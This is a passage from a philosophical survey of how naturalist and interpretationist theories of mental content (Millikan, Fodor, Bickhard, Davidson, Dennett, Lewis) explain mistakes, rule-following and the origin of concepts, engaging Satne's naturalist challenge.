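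Jerry Fodor raised a general version of the problem. Suppose some rabbits evolve neurons that fire when a dog is near and make them freeze. Those rabbits survive better, and the trait spreads. We can say that selection favoured sensitivity to dogs or that it favoured sensitivity to things that look like dogs, and both descriptions fit what happened. A rabbit that freezes at a stuffed dog has made a mistake according to the first description but not the second.

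According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan and Karen Neander replied that, unlike mere lookalikes, dogs eat rabbits, so avoiding dogs explains the rabbits' success. Nicholas Agar objected that, by the same reasoning, the neurons should represent predators of a certain kind rather than dogs.

Naturalists have since refined their answers, but they disagree about which responses are mistakes. A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving objects. On Millikan's theory, the frog's inner signal represents food, because the tongue mechanism served its function in the past when the signal coincided with food. Neander argues that a visual system can only have been selected for responding to things that affect it. Nutritional value does not affect the frog's eyes, so on her theory the signal represents something small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at an inedible pellet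 is mistaken on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's. On either theory, a brain-damaged frog that tries to catch the experimenter's hand is mistaken.

So even if Fodor is right that selection leaves some indeterminacy, it doesn't follow that any behaviour at all can count as correct. Satne, who sets functional theories aside on Fodor's grounds, can still reply that the pellet case raises the question she wants answered, which is whether the frog has misapplied one concept or correctly applied another.

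Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show that functional theories can give the wrong standard. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These mutants enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. The trait spreads only because the climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it. The presence or absence of snorf may explain why the mechanism evolved, but it doesn't guide the kimu when they see the flag.

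### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to explain error without functions. Suppose that dogs cause a certain brain state in Joan, and that foxes sometimes cause it too when the light is poor. On his account, the state means dog, not dog-or-fox, because foxes cause it only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped causing it, dogs could still cause it. Fodor calls this dependence asymmetric. It must also hold at a given time, not just reflect which connection came first. Otherwise, the salivation of Pavlov's dog might count as meaning food, since the dog salivates at a bell only because food made it salivate earlier.

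The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa point out that a microelectrode could cause Joan's brain state whether or not dogs could. They also consider jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called "jade". If either mineral stopped causing thoughts of jade, the other would too, so the dependence is symmetric. In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2009) describes a poison molecule that mimics one of the brain's chemical messengers. The poison can attach to a receptor only because the messenger can, but the messenger's ability to attach does not depend on the poison's. This dependence is asymmetric, yet the neuron has at most malfunctioned, not formed a false belief.

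The most serious objection is that Fodor needs to explain why the dependence holds. The natural answer is that Joan's brain state means dog and that she mistakes foxes for dogs, but this assumes the fact about meaning that the theory is supposed to explain. Fodor could accept the dependence as basic, without explanation. He might then have a correct test for what a state means, but not an account of how Joan came to have a state that passes it.

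### Errors the system can detect

Even if the frog is mistaken when it snaps at a pellet, nothing so far implies that it could find out. Bickhard argues that a theory of representation must explain how a system can detect its own errors, even if only occasionally and fallibly, because a system that can't detect its errors can't learn or use them to guide its behaviour. He thinks the theories of Millikan, Dretske and Fodor all fail this test. On Millikan's theory, for instance, what the frog's signal represents depends on evolutionary history, which the frog can't consult. Even if the frog knew what its signal represented, it would need independent access to the object in front of it to check whether the two matched.

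Bickhard also uses the example of a lion that suddenly comes into existence and is molecule for molecule identical to a lion in the zoo. On Millikan's theory, the new lion's heart has no function, although it pumps blood just as well. Bickhard concludes that having a function, in Millikan's sense, makes no difference to what an animal does. Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as one of the most influential new approaches, allows functions to come from learning and from past contributions to an individual's own survival, as well as from natural selection. The new lion's heart would then presumably have a function once it had kept the lion alive for a while.

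Bickhard's own theory begins with processes that have to keep working in order to exist. A candle flame sustains itself by melting wax and drawing in oxygen, but it can't change what it does if conditions change. A bacterium can adjust, swimming on when it is heading towards more sugar and tumbling when it is heading towards less. Each activity helps the organism to survive only in certain environments, so by starting it, the organism in effect anticipates that it is in one of them. A frog preparing to flick its tongue and eat is ready for a certain range of results. If something outside that range happens, the anticipation is false for the frog itself. The frog can detect this without a view from outside, because both the preparation and the result show up as states of the frog.

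The bottling machine also compares one internal state with another. But the frog would die if its activities went wrong too often, and this important difference gives a reason to call some results failures without mentioning an owner. Still, if a pellet felt and tasted exactly like a fly, the frog would swallow it without detecting anything wrong. If its mouth were numb, it might register a failure after catching a real fly. The frog detects that things have not gone as anticipated, which is different from detecting that the object was not food.

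A defender of Millikan can reply to Bickhard that evolutionary history determines what counts as a mistake, while a mechanism in the animal detects signs that it has made one, without needing access to that history. When a rat eats something poisonous, falls ill and avoids that taste afterwards, its later behaviour depends on whether it broke the rule against eating poison. In a crude way, the rat is responding to that rule. A male hoverfly that chases a pebble also falls short of a standard, but he doesn't respond to the failure and will chase a similar pebble again.

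The rat's case differs from the parrot's even if the rat responds only to illness, as the parrot may respond only to seeds. A trainer had to connect the seeds with right answers, but the connection between illness and poison explains why rats have the mechanism in the first place. That connection also explains how the check can be wrong. Millikan imagines a rat that eats harmless soap and then falls ill from an infection. The rat will avoid soap from then on, which does nothing to serve the mechanism's further purpose of keeping out poison. A check with a biological function can therefore be fallible, unlearned and subject to a standard. The bottling machine had no check with all three features, and a reply to Satne's regress needs one.

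It is harder to say whether the rat *evaluates* its meal. O'Shea (2012), in *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature*, distinguishes between norms that come from natural selection and the norms of what Wilfrid Sellars called the space of reasons, in which thinkers justify their claims and criticise each other's. Following Sellars, O'Shea suggests that human perception involves both. One could then accept much of Millikan's account of animals while denying that it explains what people do when they reason. On this view, the rat can be wrong to avoid soap, but it has not judged that soap is poisonous. Unlike the rat, the child who changes 171 to 181 can justify the change by saying that seven and four make eleven.

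Millikan thinks ordinary human purposes must be biological too. If they were not, she argues, belief, desire and inference would be accidental by-products of systems that evolved for something else. That is a good reason to think the child's reasoning has a function. But a function of helping our ancestors survive would not by itself explain why "seven and four make eleven" is a good reason for changing the answer.

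## How do interpretationists explain mistakes?

Interpretationists start from reasons like the one the child gives for changing 171 to 181. On their view, a creature makes a mistake when the interpretation that best makes sense of its behaviour as a whole includes a false belief or a misused word.

### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

In 1973 Davidson asked what an observer would need to know to understand a speaker if she began with no knowledge of his language or opinions. He called understanding a speaker from this starting point radical interpretation. Few people ever have to do it, but according to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson always takes the radical interpreter's position when he asks what belief is.

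Suppose a stranger says "zot" whenever it starts to rain. The interpreter could guess what "zot" means if she knew he believed it was raining, but she cannot tell what he believes without knowing what "zot" means. To get started, she assumes that he notices the rain as she does and is right about it. She is applying the principle of charity, which means treating him as mostly right about the surroundings they share and as broadly consistent.

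She can then note which sentences he accepts and when, and match the simplest ones to what is going on around them both. She looks for words that recur, and uses them to work out when his other sentences would be true, including ones he has never spoken. She also attributes desires to him, and checks whether the beliefs and desires together explain what he does. If "zot" means that it is raining and he dislikes getting wet, he should go indoors. If he runs outside with a bucket, she has to change something, though perhaps only her view of what he wants.

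Davidson modeled the part about sentences on the logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* points out that this was not an obvious choice, because "snow is white" and "grass is green" are both true but differ in meaning. But the interpreter needs a single theory that correctly gives the conditions under which all of the speaker's sentences are true, and a bad guess about "snow" will cause trouble in every other sentence that contains the word.

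Interpretationists attribute a mistake to a speaker when interpreting one remark charitably would make too much of what the speaker says or does elsewhere seem mistaken. Suppose Tom looks at a brown moth on the curtain and says, "There's a butterfly." Ann can see that it is a moth. Either Tom means butterfly by "butterfly" and has a false belief about the insect, or he uses the word for moths as well and has said something true. Ann can't tell which from the remark alone.

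If Tom goes closer, sees the feathery antennae and says, "Oh, it's a moth," Ann should conclude that he had a false belief. If he complains that butterflies have eaten his jumper again, and hangs up lavender to keep them out of the wardrobe, she would do better to take "butterfly" to include moths when he says it. In *Davidson Review*, Bennett describes a hearer who makes this second kind of adjustment, taking a speaker's "connive" to mean "conspire".

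Tom might also call every moth a butterfly while knowing that moths and butterflies are different insects, and be ready to take an entomologist's word for which is which. He would then resemble Berg's speaker, who calls both elms and beeches "elms" and is right every time according to Warren's dispositional theory. Ann can say that Tom keeps making a mistake, because his readiness to accept correction makes little sense if "butterfly" already covers moths for him.

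Ann compares Tom's word with her own, but Davidson does not think Tom has to use words as other people do. In *The Second Person* (1992), Davidson imagines a world with only two speakers, one who speaks Sherpa and one who speaks English, who understand each other. He also mentions that his mother kept a record of the language he spoke when he was three. Nobody else in the family spoke it, but she understood him.

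On this account, the standard for a speaker's words comes from his intention to be understood in a certain way. He fails to meet this standard if he speaks in a way that prevents his hearer from understanding him as he intends. Usually the best way to be understood is to talk as one's listeners do, which is why departures from common usage often look like errors. Davidson treats arithmetic differently because adding has an explicit procedure that people can learn and describe, so "following a rule" fits adding better than it fits ordinary talk.

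### Can anyone believe something without the idea of being wrong?

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple, and the dog, who hasn't seen this, barks up the oak. Malcolm thought it natural and almost certainly right to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. If the dog does think this, it has made a mistake.

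Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), denies that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and a person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight. We could find out whether she believed one and not the other, but it is hard to make sense of that question for the dog. A belief about a tree also requires other beliefs, for example that trees grow, have leaves or needles, and burn. Davidson admits that these points show only that there probably can't be *much* thought without language.

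Davidson's main argument is that nobody can have a belief without the concept of belief, and that nobody can have that concept without language. He had already connected belief with the concept of belief in *Thought and Talk* (1975). In *Rational Animals* he supports the first claim with an example. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, finds no coin, and is surprised. To be surprised, he must not only change his belief but also be aware of the contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, so he must have a belief about a belief. He then claims that having any single belief requires a general stock of beliefs, and that nobody could have that stock without being open to surprises of this kind.

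A belief can be true or false, so having the concept of belief requires the idea that one can be mistaken. In *The Emergence of Thought* (1997), Davidson applies this to concepts in general. Mice are very good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes, but they don't have the concept of a cat unless they understand what it is to judge that something is a cat when it isn't. By this test, the dog barking at the oak has not misapplied a concept, because it has not applied one at all.

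The first step is weakest where it moves from changing one's mind to noticing that one has changed it. Suppose the dog sniffs around the oak, finds no trace of the cat, and tries the maple. Something in the dog has changed because it did not find what it was prepared to find. Davidson would say that the dog was at most startled. But he mostly asserts, rather than shows, that a believer must also be able to think of the earlier belief as false.

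The second step is weaker still, as Davidson knew. He discusses Donald Weiss's story of Arthur, a sort of superdog from another planet who grows up alone and without language. Arthur finds a metal that he can't hammer flat even after heating it. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds. Davidson accepts that if Arthur is surprised, then he has beliefs and can reflect on them. His only objection is that Weiss's description begs the question. To deny that Arthur has beliefs, Davidson needs to show that the idea of objective truth can come only from communicating with others, and he writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

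Adina Roskies objects that the argument uses "concept of belief" in more than one sense. She distinguishes several senses, including one that involves the ability to attribute mental states, and argues that psychological evidence about children and animals shows the argument is unsound whichever sense is used. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

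### Two creatures and a table

Davidson offered an analogy in place of the missing proof. If he were bolted to the ground, he could tell the direction of a tree but not its distance. If he were free to move, he could take a second bearing and work out the distance from where the two lines cross. He suggested that our idea of an objective world comes from a similar triangulation, with a different creature at each of the two observation points.

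In his later essays, Davidson explains what the triangle is for. Suppose a child learns to say "table" when there is a table in front of her. We need a reason to say that she is responding to the table rather than to the pattern of light at her eyes, since the pattern is there every time she says the word and would produce the same word without a table. Davidson answers that we and the child both find tables similar, and we find her responses to them similar. The table is the cause we share with her. He argues that without a second creature, nothing would make it true that she was responding to one point in the causal chain rather than another.

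The triangle also allows for error. Some monkeys have different calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and a monkey that hears the eagle call hides without having seen the eagle. If a monkey gives the eagle call when there is no eagle, the two animals' reactions no longer match. Kathrin Glüer points out that this mismatch doesn't determine which of them has deviated, only that at least one has. Nor does it give either monkey the idea of a mistake. Davidson agrees, and he holds that thought requires not only this simple kind of triangulation but also that the two creatures be able to talk to each other.

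Claudine Verheggen gives the most thorough defence of the argument. In *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* (2018), she explains that many philosophers think what we mean depends partly on our physical surroundings, and many think it depends partly on other people. Davidson's distinctive claim is that physical surroundings can help fix meaning only through other people.

Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, separates the distance problem, which is the one about the table and the light, from the aspect problem. The aspect problem would remain even if we knew that a creature was responding to something a certain distance away. Suppose it makes the same sound in front of several lawns. It might be responding to the colour, the grass, the flatness, or any of the endless other things lawns have in common. Verheggen argues that only the creature can settle this, by treating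 some things as the same and others as different. But two things must then be able to seem the same to the creature without being the same. Otherwise whatever seemed right to it would be right, and no standard would apply to it.

Two people who talk to each other can draw this distinction. They can disagree about whether a bluish lawn counts as green, and settle the matter without relying on either person's say-so alone. A creature that had always been alone could disagree with its earlier self, but it alone would decide which of them was right. Verheggen concludes that such a creature could have neither the idea of objective correctness nor thoughts.

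Kirk Ludwig objected that adding a second individual changes nothing, since the causes of two creatures' responses may be just as ambiguous as the causes of one's. Verheggen replies that Ludwig looks at the pair from outside, whereas the explanation works only from the point of view of the people who are talking. She doesn't try to explain thought in terms of something simpler, and she doesn't believe that anyone can.

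*Communication and Rational Responsiveness to the World* (Briscoe 2007) offers a better case against Verheggen's claim about the solitary creature. It argues, against Davidson and Robert Brandom, that someone reasoning alone already distinguishes between how she takes things to be and how they are. Suppose a castaway who has always lived alone works out that she should have 38 eggs, counts 28, and looks for her mistake. She had no say in how many eggs there were. Verheggen could answer that the castaway still decides what counts as counting correctly. But two people also have to decide that between them, and Davidson insists that their agreement doesn't make them right. If something else does, Verheggen needs to explain why the castaway couldn't appeal to it too.

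Lynch (2017), in *Triangular Normativity?*, objects to the argument on different grounds. He divides Davidson's account into two phases. In the first, creatures react to each other's reactions, which makes their behaviour more complicated but gives them no grasp of right and wrong. In the second, they intend each other to understand them. This introduces a standard, but an intention is already a thought, so Davidson has presupposed what he set out to explain.

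Lynch also argues that nobody could fill the gap between the two phases. He imagines two creatures who say "That's true" and "That's false" of the same remarks. One understands truth and falsity, while the other only sorts the remarks into those he would feel compelled to make himself and those he wouldn't. An interpreter who knew only their behaviour could not tell them apart.

This is a serious objection to anyone who tries to construct the idea of error from patterns of reaction, but Verheggen isn't trying to do that. An interpretationist could also deny that the two creatures differ. If the second would look for evidence, withdraw remarks and apologise for them whenever the first would, it is not clear what he is supposed to lack. Lynch, who is sympathetic to John McDowell, would reply that when the second creature withdraws a false remark, its falsity is not his reason for doing so.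 That reply works only if there is a fact about his reasons that even a perfect interpreter could miss, and interpretationists deny that there are such facts.

### Interpretation without language

Interpretationism does not require language, although Davidson does. Daniel Dennett's version relies on what he called the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. According to *Interpretivism and norms* (Curry, 2020), Davidson thinks that a creature's beliefs are fixed by the interpretation that makes it most intelligible as a rational agent, while Dennett thinks they are fixed by the interpretation that yields the most, and the most useful, predictions.

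Malcolm's dog easily meets Dennett's requirement. If we treat it as believing that the cat is in the oak, we can predict that it will stay at the oak, and that it would run to the maple if the cat mewed there. The belief is false, so the dog is mistaken, whether or not it has the concept of a mistake. As Briscoe explains, Dennett holds that the patterns in the dog's behaviour exist whether or not anyone notices them, so the dog only has to be interpretable. On Briscoe's reading, Davidson requires that someone actually interpret it.

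An obvious worry is that interpretationism attributes beliefs to too many things. Davidson imagines an observer who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and explains the movements of one by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. The observer is wrong, even though he may have no better explanation. The designers had that desire, and the missile has nothing like the range of behaviour of a thinking creature.

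Dennett's view can avoid some of these cases, because predictions based on belief have to compete with predictions based on how a thing works. If we treat the calculator that can't carry tens as trying to add, we predict 181 for 57 + 124 and are wrong every time, whereas knowing about the fault lets us correctly predict 171. So there is little reason to say that the calculator has made a mistake in adding. By contrast, treating John as someone who is adding predicts nearly all his answers, and also what he will do when someone points out a slip.

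Predictive success may still be the wrong test. In *Whither Normativity?*, Beisecker (2017) observes that we often want to know what people are thinking precisely when they have not done what we expected. He suggests that people are as predictable as they are because others have trained them to act as they should. He also describes a third interpretationist view, Bruno Mölder's, on which a person believes something if the accepted standards for ascribing beliefs allow us to ascribe it to her. Mölder doesn't assume that she will behave largely rationally, so she can fall far short of the norms interpreters apply to her.

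David Lewis did not require language either. According to *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, he reformulated Davidson's problem in 1974 to cover agents who don't speak. Davidson had asked what evidence an interpreter could use, whereas Lewis asked how the physical facts determine what anyone believes or means.

In response to Kripke's quus problem, Davidson argued that the longer we succeed in interpreting Jones as an adder, the better our grounds for expecting her to go on adding. He regarded interpretations that fit all possible evidence equally well as harmless alternatives, like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. This doesn't explain why Jones means plus and not a function that differs from it only for numbers too long for anyone to read.

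Lewis answered in a 1983 paper that some meanings are more natural than others, and that the best interpretation assigns the more natural ones where the evidence leaves a choice. All cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of quadding are not. Lewis wrote that "quadding is worse by a disjunction", because its definition has an extra "or". This gives the interpretationist a reason to prefer the simpler function, which the dispositionalist lacked in Berg's example of temporal quaddition.

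Naturalness gives less help with Smith, who never carries. Adding without carrying is a tidy operation, and cipher clerks once used it to disguise coded messages. If we had only Smith's written answers, naturalness would hardly justify calling her mistaken whenever a sum needed a carry, so an interpreter would have to look at what she does with the eggs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections to Lewis. Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that would cover both the properties that matter in physics and mathematical functions such as addition. Others object that Jones knows what she means by "+" without inferring it from facts about naturalness. This objection is not decisive as it stands, since people can recognise water without knowing any chemistry. But we give Jones an authority about what she means that nobody has about water, and Lewis's theory doesn't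 explain why.

Ordinary words raise a further difficulty. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* notes, following Noam Chomsky, that sea water contains far more besides H2O than a cup of tea does, yet we call only the sea water "water". And "soup" does not name a natural kind. The meanings of such words seem to depend on what interests us, so a preference for the properties of physics would do little to pick them out.

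James Shaw's 2023 revision keeps Lewis's idea but does not tie it to physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shaw holds that we mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform way of continuing the clearly good applications we already make. He uses "regular" and "uniform" in their everyday senses, so his account suits a concept like soup better than Lewis's natural properties do. But because the proposal starts from applications that are already clearly good, it explains how a standard extends to new cases better than it explains what made the first cases correct.

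### Could a better interpretation cancel John's mistake?

In *Interaction and self-correction*, Satne argues that interpretationists can't distinguish misapplying a concept from not applying it at all. On her account of the view, an error is only something an interpreter attributes to make sense of behaviour, and a better interpretation can always cancel the attribution. For example, if one interpreter says that John added badly when he answered 171, a later one may say that he was doing something else correctly. Satne adds that the principle of charity requires interpreters to attribute as little error as possible, which seems to favour the later interpretation.

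If charity meant only that, the objection would be hard to answer, because for any answer John gives there is some operation on which it is correct. But an interpreter has to make sense of John as a whole. Suppose he gave correct sums all morning, was working out the total on a bill when he wrote 171, and crossed it out when someone showed him the missing ten. All of this is intelligible if the interpreter takes him to have been adding and to have forgotten to carry. If the interpreter instead takes him to have switched to another operation for a single sum, his answer is correct, but the interpreter can't explain why he switched or why he crossed the answer out.

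Interpretationists can also deny that an actual interpreter's opinion settles whether John was adding. The best interpretation settles that, even if nobody has found it, just as a patient's disease doesn't change when a doctor revises the diagnosis. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* argues that any fact may bear on which interpretation is correct. For example, we shouldn't deny that bees perceive ultraviolet colours merely because we can't see them. The interpreter's own interests shouldn't decide the interpretation either, so when we interpret a lion, the lion's interests matter, not ours.

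This reply suits Lewis and Dennett better than Davidson. Verheggen denies that Davidson ever thought it enough for a speaker to be interpretable, and holds that a speaker must actually have talked with others. But this is a condition for having thoughts at all. John meets it because he has talked to people all his life, and it doesn't follow that whoever is marking his work decides what he was thinking.

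The reply assumes that one interpretation is best. Dennett allows that two interpretations might predict someone's behaviour equally well over the long run and still disagree about crucial cases, in which case there would be no fact about which was right. Curry goes further, using an example in which a priest and a deacon agree about everything a parishioner says, does and feels. She attends mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but says she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing." The priest thinks she believes in the resurrection, but the deacon thinks she doesn't. Curry argues that people use many different norms when they attribute beliefs, that none of these norms alone fixes what she believes, and that the priest and the deacon might both be right.

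If Curry is right about John as well, one interpreter could truly say that he misapplied addition and another that he didn't. Davidson's comparison with temperature scales doesn't help, because two people who disagree about whether John made a mistake are not giving the same reading in different units. But Curry's example works because the parishioner's own behaviour supports two conflicting interpretations, and John's doesn't. Wittgenstein's pupil who writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4 is a closer match to the parishioner. It may be unsettled whether the pupil is making mistakes, and a theory that left it unsettled would then describe him accurately. Satne's objection therefore holds only for some cases. Her other charge, that the interpreter's own concept of error remains unexplained, applies even where the best interpretation is beyond dispute.

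## Does requiring articulated thought leave its origin unexplained?

An interpreter needs the concept of a mistake, and on Davidson's view so does anyone who has beliefs. Satne objects that interpretationists rely on this concept without explaining how anyone comes to have it.

### The naturalist challenge

The objection is part of what Satne calls the naturalist challenge in *Interaction and self-correction*. A theory that treats thinkers as part of nature has to explain how creatures with thought and language evolved from creatures with neither. It also has to explain how children learn concepts and a first language, without presupposing what they are learning or appealing to anything outside nature. These explanations also have to justify attributing beliefs and desires to children and animals. Satne doesn't require the attributions to be literally true, but they have to be justified by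 abilities that the child or animal shows in its behaviour.

Davidson's requirement that a believer have the concept of error makes the origin of thought harder to explain. Suppose some of our distant ancestors lacked that concept. By Davidson's test they had no beliefs, however well they hunted or remembered where to find water. Their descendants had beliefs, a language and the concept of error. Evolution usually modifies something that already exists, but Davidson doesn't describe anything simpler than belief that evolution could have modified to produce it.

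The same difficulty arises as a child develops. A toddler points at a horse and says "dog", and her father says, "No, that's a horse." To understand this as a correction, she must already have some idea of being wrong. If she merely stops saying "dog" when horses are around, she has changed her behaviour, but on Davidson's account she has not yet had a thought about horses. He doesn't explain how a series of such changes could amount to a thought.

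Davidson admits that we explain animals' behaviour by talking of their intentions and desires, and says "we have no better way". Satne thinks this makes such attributions mere ways of talking, which nothing in the animals' behaviour justifies. This part of her charge is weaker than the others. She accepts attributions that are not literally true, so Davidson could reply that Malcolm's dog can track a cat and wait for it, and that these abilities explain why it is useful to talk as if the dog had beliefs. But he would still have to say how such abilities are related to belief.

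Satne believes that a similar argument, with adjustments, works against Dennett. But Dennett doesn't require a creature to have the concept of error to have beliefs. On his view, animals could have had beliefs long before any of them could interpret another. He still has to explain how interpretation developed, but he doesn't have to explain the origins of belief and of the concept of belief together. The naturalist challenge is therefore mainly a problem for theories that, like Davidson's, require articulated thought for any thought at all.

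### Learning what "green" means

The child's difficulty with "dog" has a more general form. Ginsborg describes a child who puts a green spoon into a box of green things and leaves a blue spoon out. Suppose she can do this correctly only by following the rule that all the green things go in the box. To grasp that rule, she must already have the concept green, so she can't learn the concept by sorting. Nor can a child learn a concept from any other exercise that she can do correctly only if she already grasps a rule containing that concept.

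Thornton (2021), in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity*, sets out a stricter version by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor distinguishes learning a concept, which is a rational process, from getting one by surgery, a pill or a bang on the head. He thinks the only rational way to learn a concept is to form a hypothesis and test it. To learn the concept green, a child would have to test the hypothesis that it applies to all green things and nothing else, but she can't consider this hypothesis unless she already has the concept. Fodor concludes that nobody learns green or any other basic concept, and then extends this conclusion to all concepts.

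Fodor thinks that thoughts are made of symbols in the brain, but Thornton points out that the argument doesn't depend on this. It does depend on the claim that only hypothesis testing would count as learning. Someone could reject that claim and say that adults train the child to react to green things until she has the concept. They would then have to explain how her training differs from a parrot's, which may give the bird the right reactions without the concept.

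McDowell says that adults cajole a child into her first language, and he describes what happens to her with Wittgenstein's phrase "light dawns gradually over the whole". Thornton objects that the phrase only summarises the fact that children learn to speak. He thinks McDowell could not easily say more. McDowell holds that reasons and meanings can't be reduced to the facts that natural science describes, and a full account of the steps from one to the other might be such a reduction.

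Thornton offers a partial solution. A child might have a limited grasp of green that she can express only by pointing and giving examples. She can sort brightly coloured toys, but a dark green bottle baffles her. When she hears adults say "green", she can test the hypothesis that they mean what she has already grasped, or something that extends it. This avoids Fodor's circle because the concept she uses in the hypothesis is cruder than the one she is learning. But as Thornton acknowledges, the cruder grasp is itself conceptual, so his account explains how a child improves a concept but not how she gets her first one. Ginsborg tries to explain that too, by arguing that the child can sense that the spoon belongs in the box before she grasps any rule.

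Fodor's circle arises only for learning. Natural selection doesn't test hypotheses, so it could have given us a concept of green without one already existing. If the concept is innate, as Fodor believed, the part of Satne's challenge about learning becomes easier to meet, but the part about evolution remains.

### Following a rule one already has

Even an innate concept would not help with another problem, which concerns how people apply a rule once they have it. Crispin Wright describes a natural picture of rule-following that he calls the modus ponens model, after the form of inference that goes from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone follows a rule on this model if we can make rational sense of the act by citing the rule and the fact that the circumstances call for it. For example:

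If the light is red, stop.

The light is red.

So stop.

The model also requires that we can specify the circumstances without mentioning the rule. A traffic light meets this condition, because a driver can see that it is red without knowing the highway code.

Boghossian argues that the model leads to a regress. Accepting the rule could cause the driver to brake without his following it, for example if thinking about it made him so nervous that his foot slipped onto the brake. To follow the rule, he has to stop because he infers from it that he should. But inferring is itself a clear case of following a rule, here modus ponens. So he would first have to infer that modus ponens applies to his two premises, and that inference would also follow a rule and so require another inference, without end.

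Boghossian calls this the inference problem and raises it against philosophers who refuse to explain meaning in simpler terms. A dispositionalist could end the regress by saying that at some point the driver is simply disposed to brake. Someone who thinks a bare disposition can never amount to being guided by a rule can't give that reply.

Wright's own objection, the minor premise problem, concerns the second line of the inference. Suppose the rule is that if a thing is green, one may call it "green". To apply this rule to a leaf, a speaker has to accept that the leaf is green, so she needs the concept green before she has the word. If all basic words worked this way, children would need concepts before they could learn to speak. Wittgenstein attributed a similar picture to Augustine and rejected it. Wright rejects it too, and concludes that in the most basic uses of language we "are not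 really guided by" anything.

Someone who thinks thought comes before language could accept that the child has the concept first. But if applying the concept to the leaf also meant following a rule, the same problem would arise for the concept, and there would be no earlier concept to appeal to.

Alexander Miller, who co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, replies that both problems depend on putting a step between accepting a rule and applying it. A driver who has learned to stop at red lights doesn't have to infer what the rule requires at a particular light. He applies it directly, which is how Miller understands Wittgenstein's remark that we follow rules blindly. He can do this because he has been trained in a practice of following such rules.

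This is a good answer to the regress. If every application of a rule required an inference, nobody could infer anything, so if people make inferences, they must apply some rules directly. It is less clear how Miller distinguishes a trained person from a trained parrot, which also responds without inferring. He holds that a person who means addition by "+" intends to keep to the standard for addition, and that nothing more basic explains why her intention concerns addition and not quaddition. He also says that we must describe training, practice and custom in terms of meaning from the start.

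Miller's account therefore does little to answer Satne. He explains how someone with the right training can follow a rule without endless inferences. But the training he describes is already training in what words mean, and he doesn't explain how a creature that has never understood anything could benefit from it. He adds only that, given the general facts of human nature, such training is almost certain to succeed.

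### Refusing the demand

Miller's position is a form of non-reductionism, the view that nobody can explain what it is to mean something without using notions such as meaning and understanding. Kripke considered a version on which meaning plus by "plus" is a basic state, unlike any sensation or disposition. He called this desperate because it leaves the nature of the state mysterious, and he could not see how any finite state of mind could rule out meaning quus instead. Colin McGinn replied that Kripke had simply assumed that meaning must be reducible. Boghossian thinks Kripke needed to show that irreducible meaning is objectionably strange, and never did.

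McDowell thinks Kripke's puzzle rests on the mistaken assumption that whatever comes into a person's mind, whether a formula, an image or a spoken instruction, has to be interpreted before it can determine which responses are correct. Each interpretation would then need another. If Jones can understand "add 2" without interpreting it, the puzzle doesn't arise, and McDowell sees no need for a theory of how meaning is possible.

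Barry Stroud argues that the puzzle expresses a demand that nothing could satisfy. Meeting it would mean explaining how someone first acquires a language by appeal to facts she could recognise without one, and rules for what it is correct to say given those facts. But she could not use the rules without understanding them, so they could help her only if she already had a language.

Stroud is right about any explanation that the learner would have to use, but Satne is asking those of us who already speak to explain how others learn to. A biologist can use her eyes to study how eyes evolved without making her explanation circular, and the explanation doesn't have to make sense to an ancestor that couldn't see. To reject Satne's request, Stroud also needs his more general claim that an account of learners would leave out their understanding if it attributed no thoughts or meanings to them. That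 may be true of an account of what understanding is, but it doesn't follow that we can say nothing informative about what came before understanding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that we can ask what makes it possible for standards of correctness to govern our words without assuming that something in the mind instructs us how to use them. Verheggen rejects reduction but accepts this question, and thinks philosophers can discover substantial conditions that any speaker must meet. Her own condition is that a speaker must have talked with someone else. This specifies what a child must do to become a thinker, but doesn't explain how a child who isn't yet a thinker manages to do it.

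### What lies between mindless nature and thought?

Davidson accepted that thought had an origin. He said that our species, and each child, goes from a stage without thought to a stage with it. He located the difficulty in our language. We have many ways of describing mindless nature, and another way of describing thought and intentional action, but "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between." Hutto and Satne (2017), in *Demystifying Davidson*, also quote him as saying that he never meant his theory to throw direct light on how people master their first concepts. Even McDowell, who opposes reduction, complained that Davidson's position "smacks of magic".

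Satne acknowledges that a gap in our explanations need not be a gap in nature. She takes the distinction from Joseph Levine, who introduced the phrase "explanatory gap" in discussing another aspect of the mind. Levine allowed that a gap in nature would be one plausible reason for our failure to explain something, but thought we should look for others when we have grounds to doubt that the gap is real.

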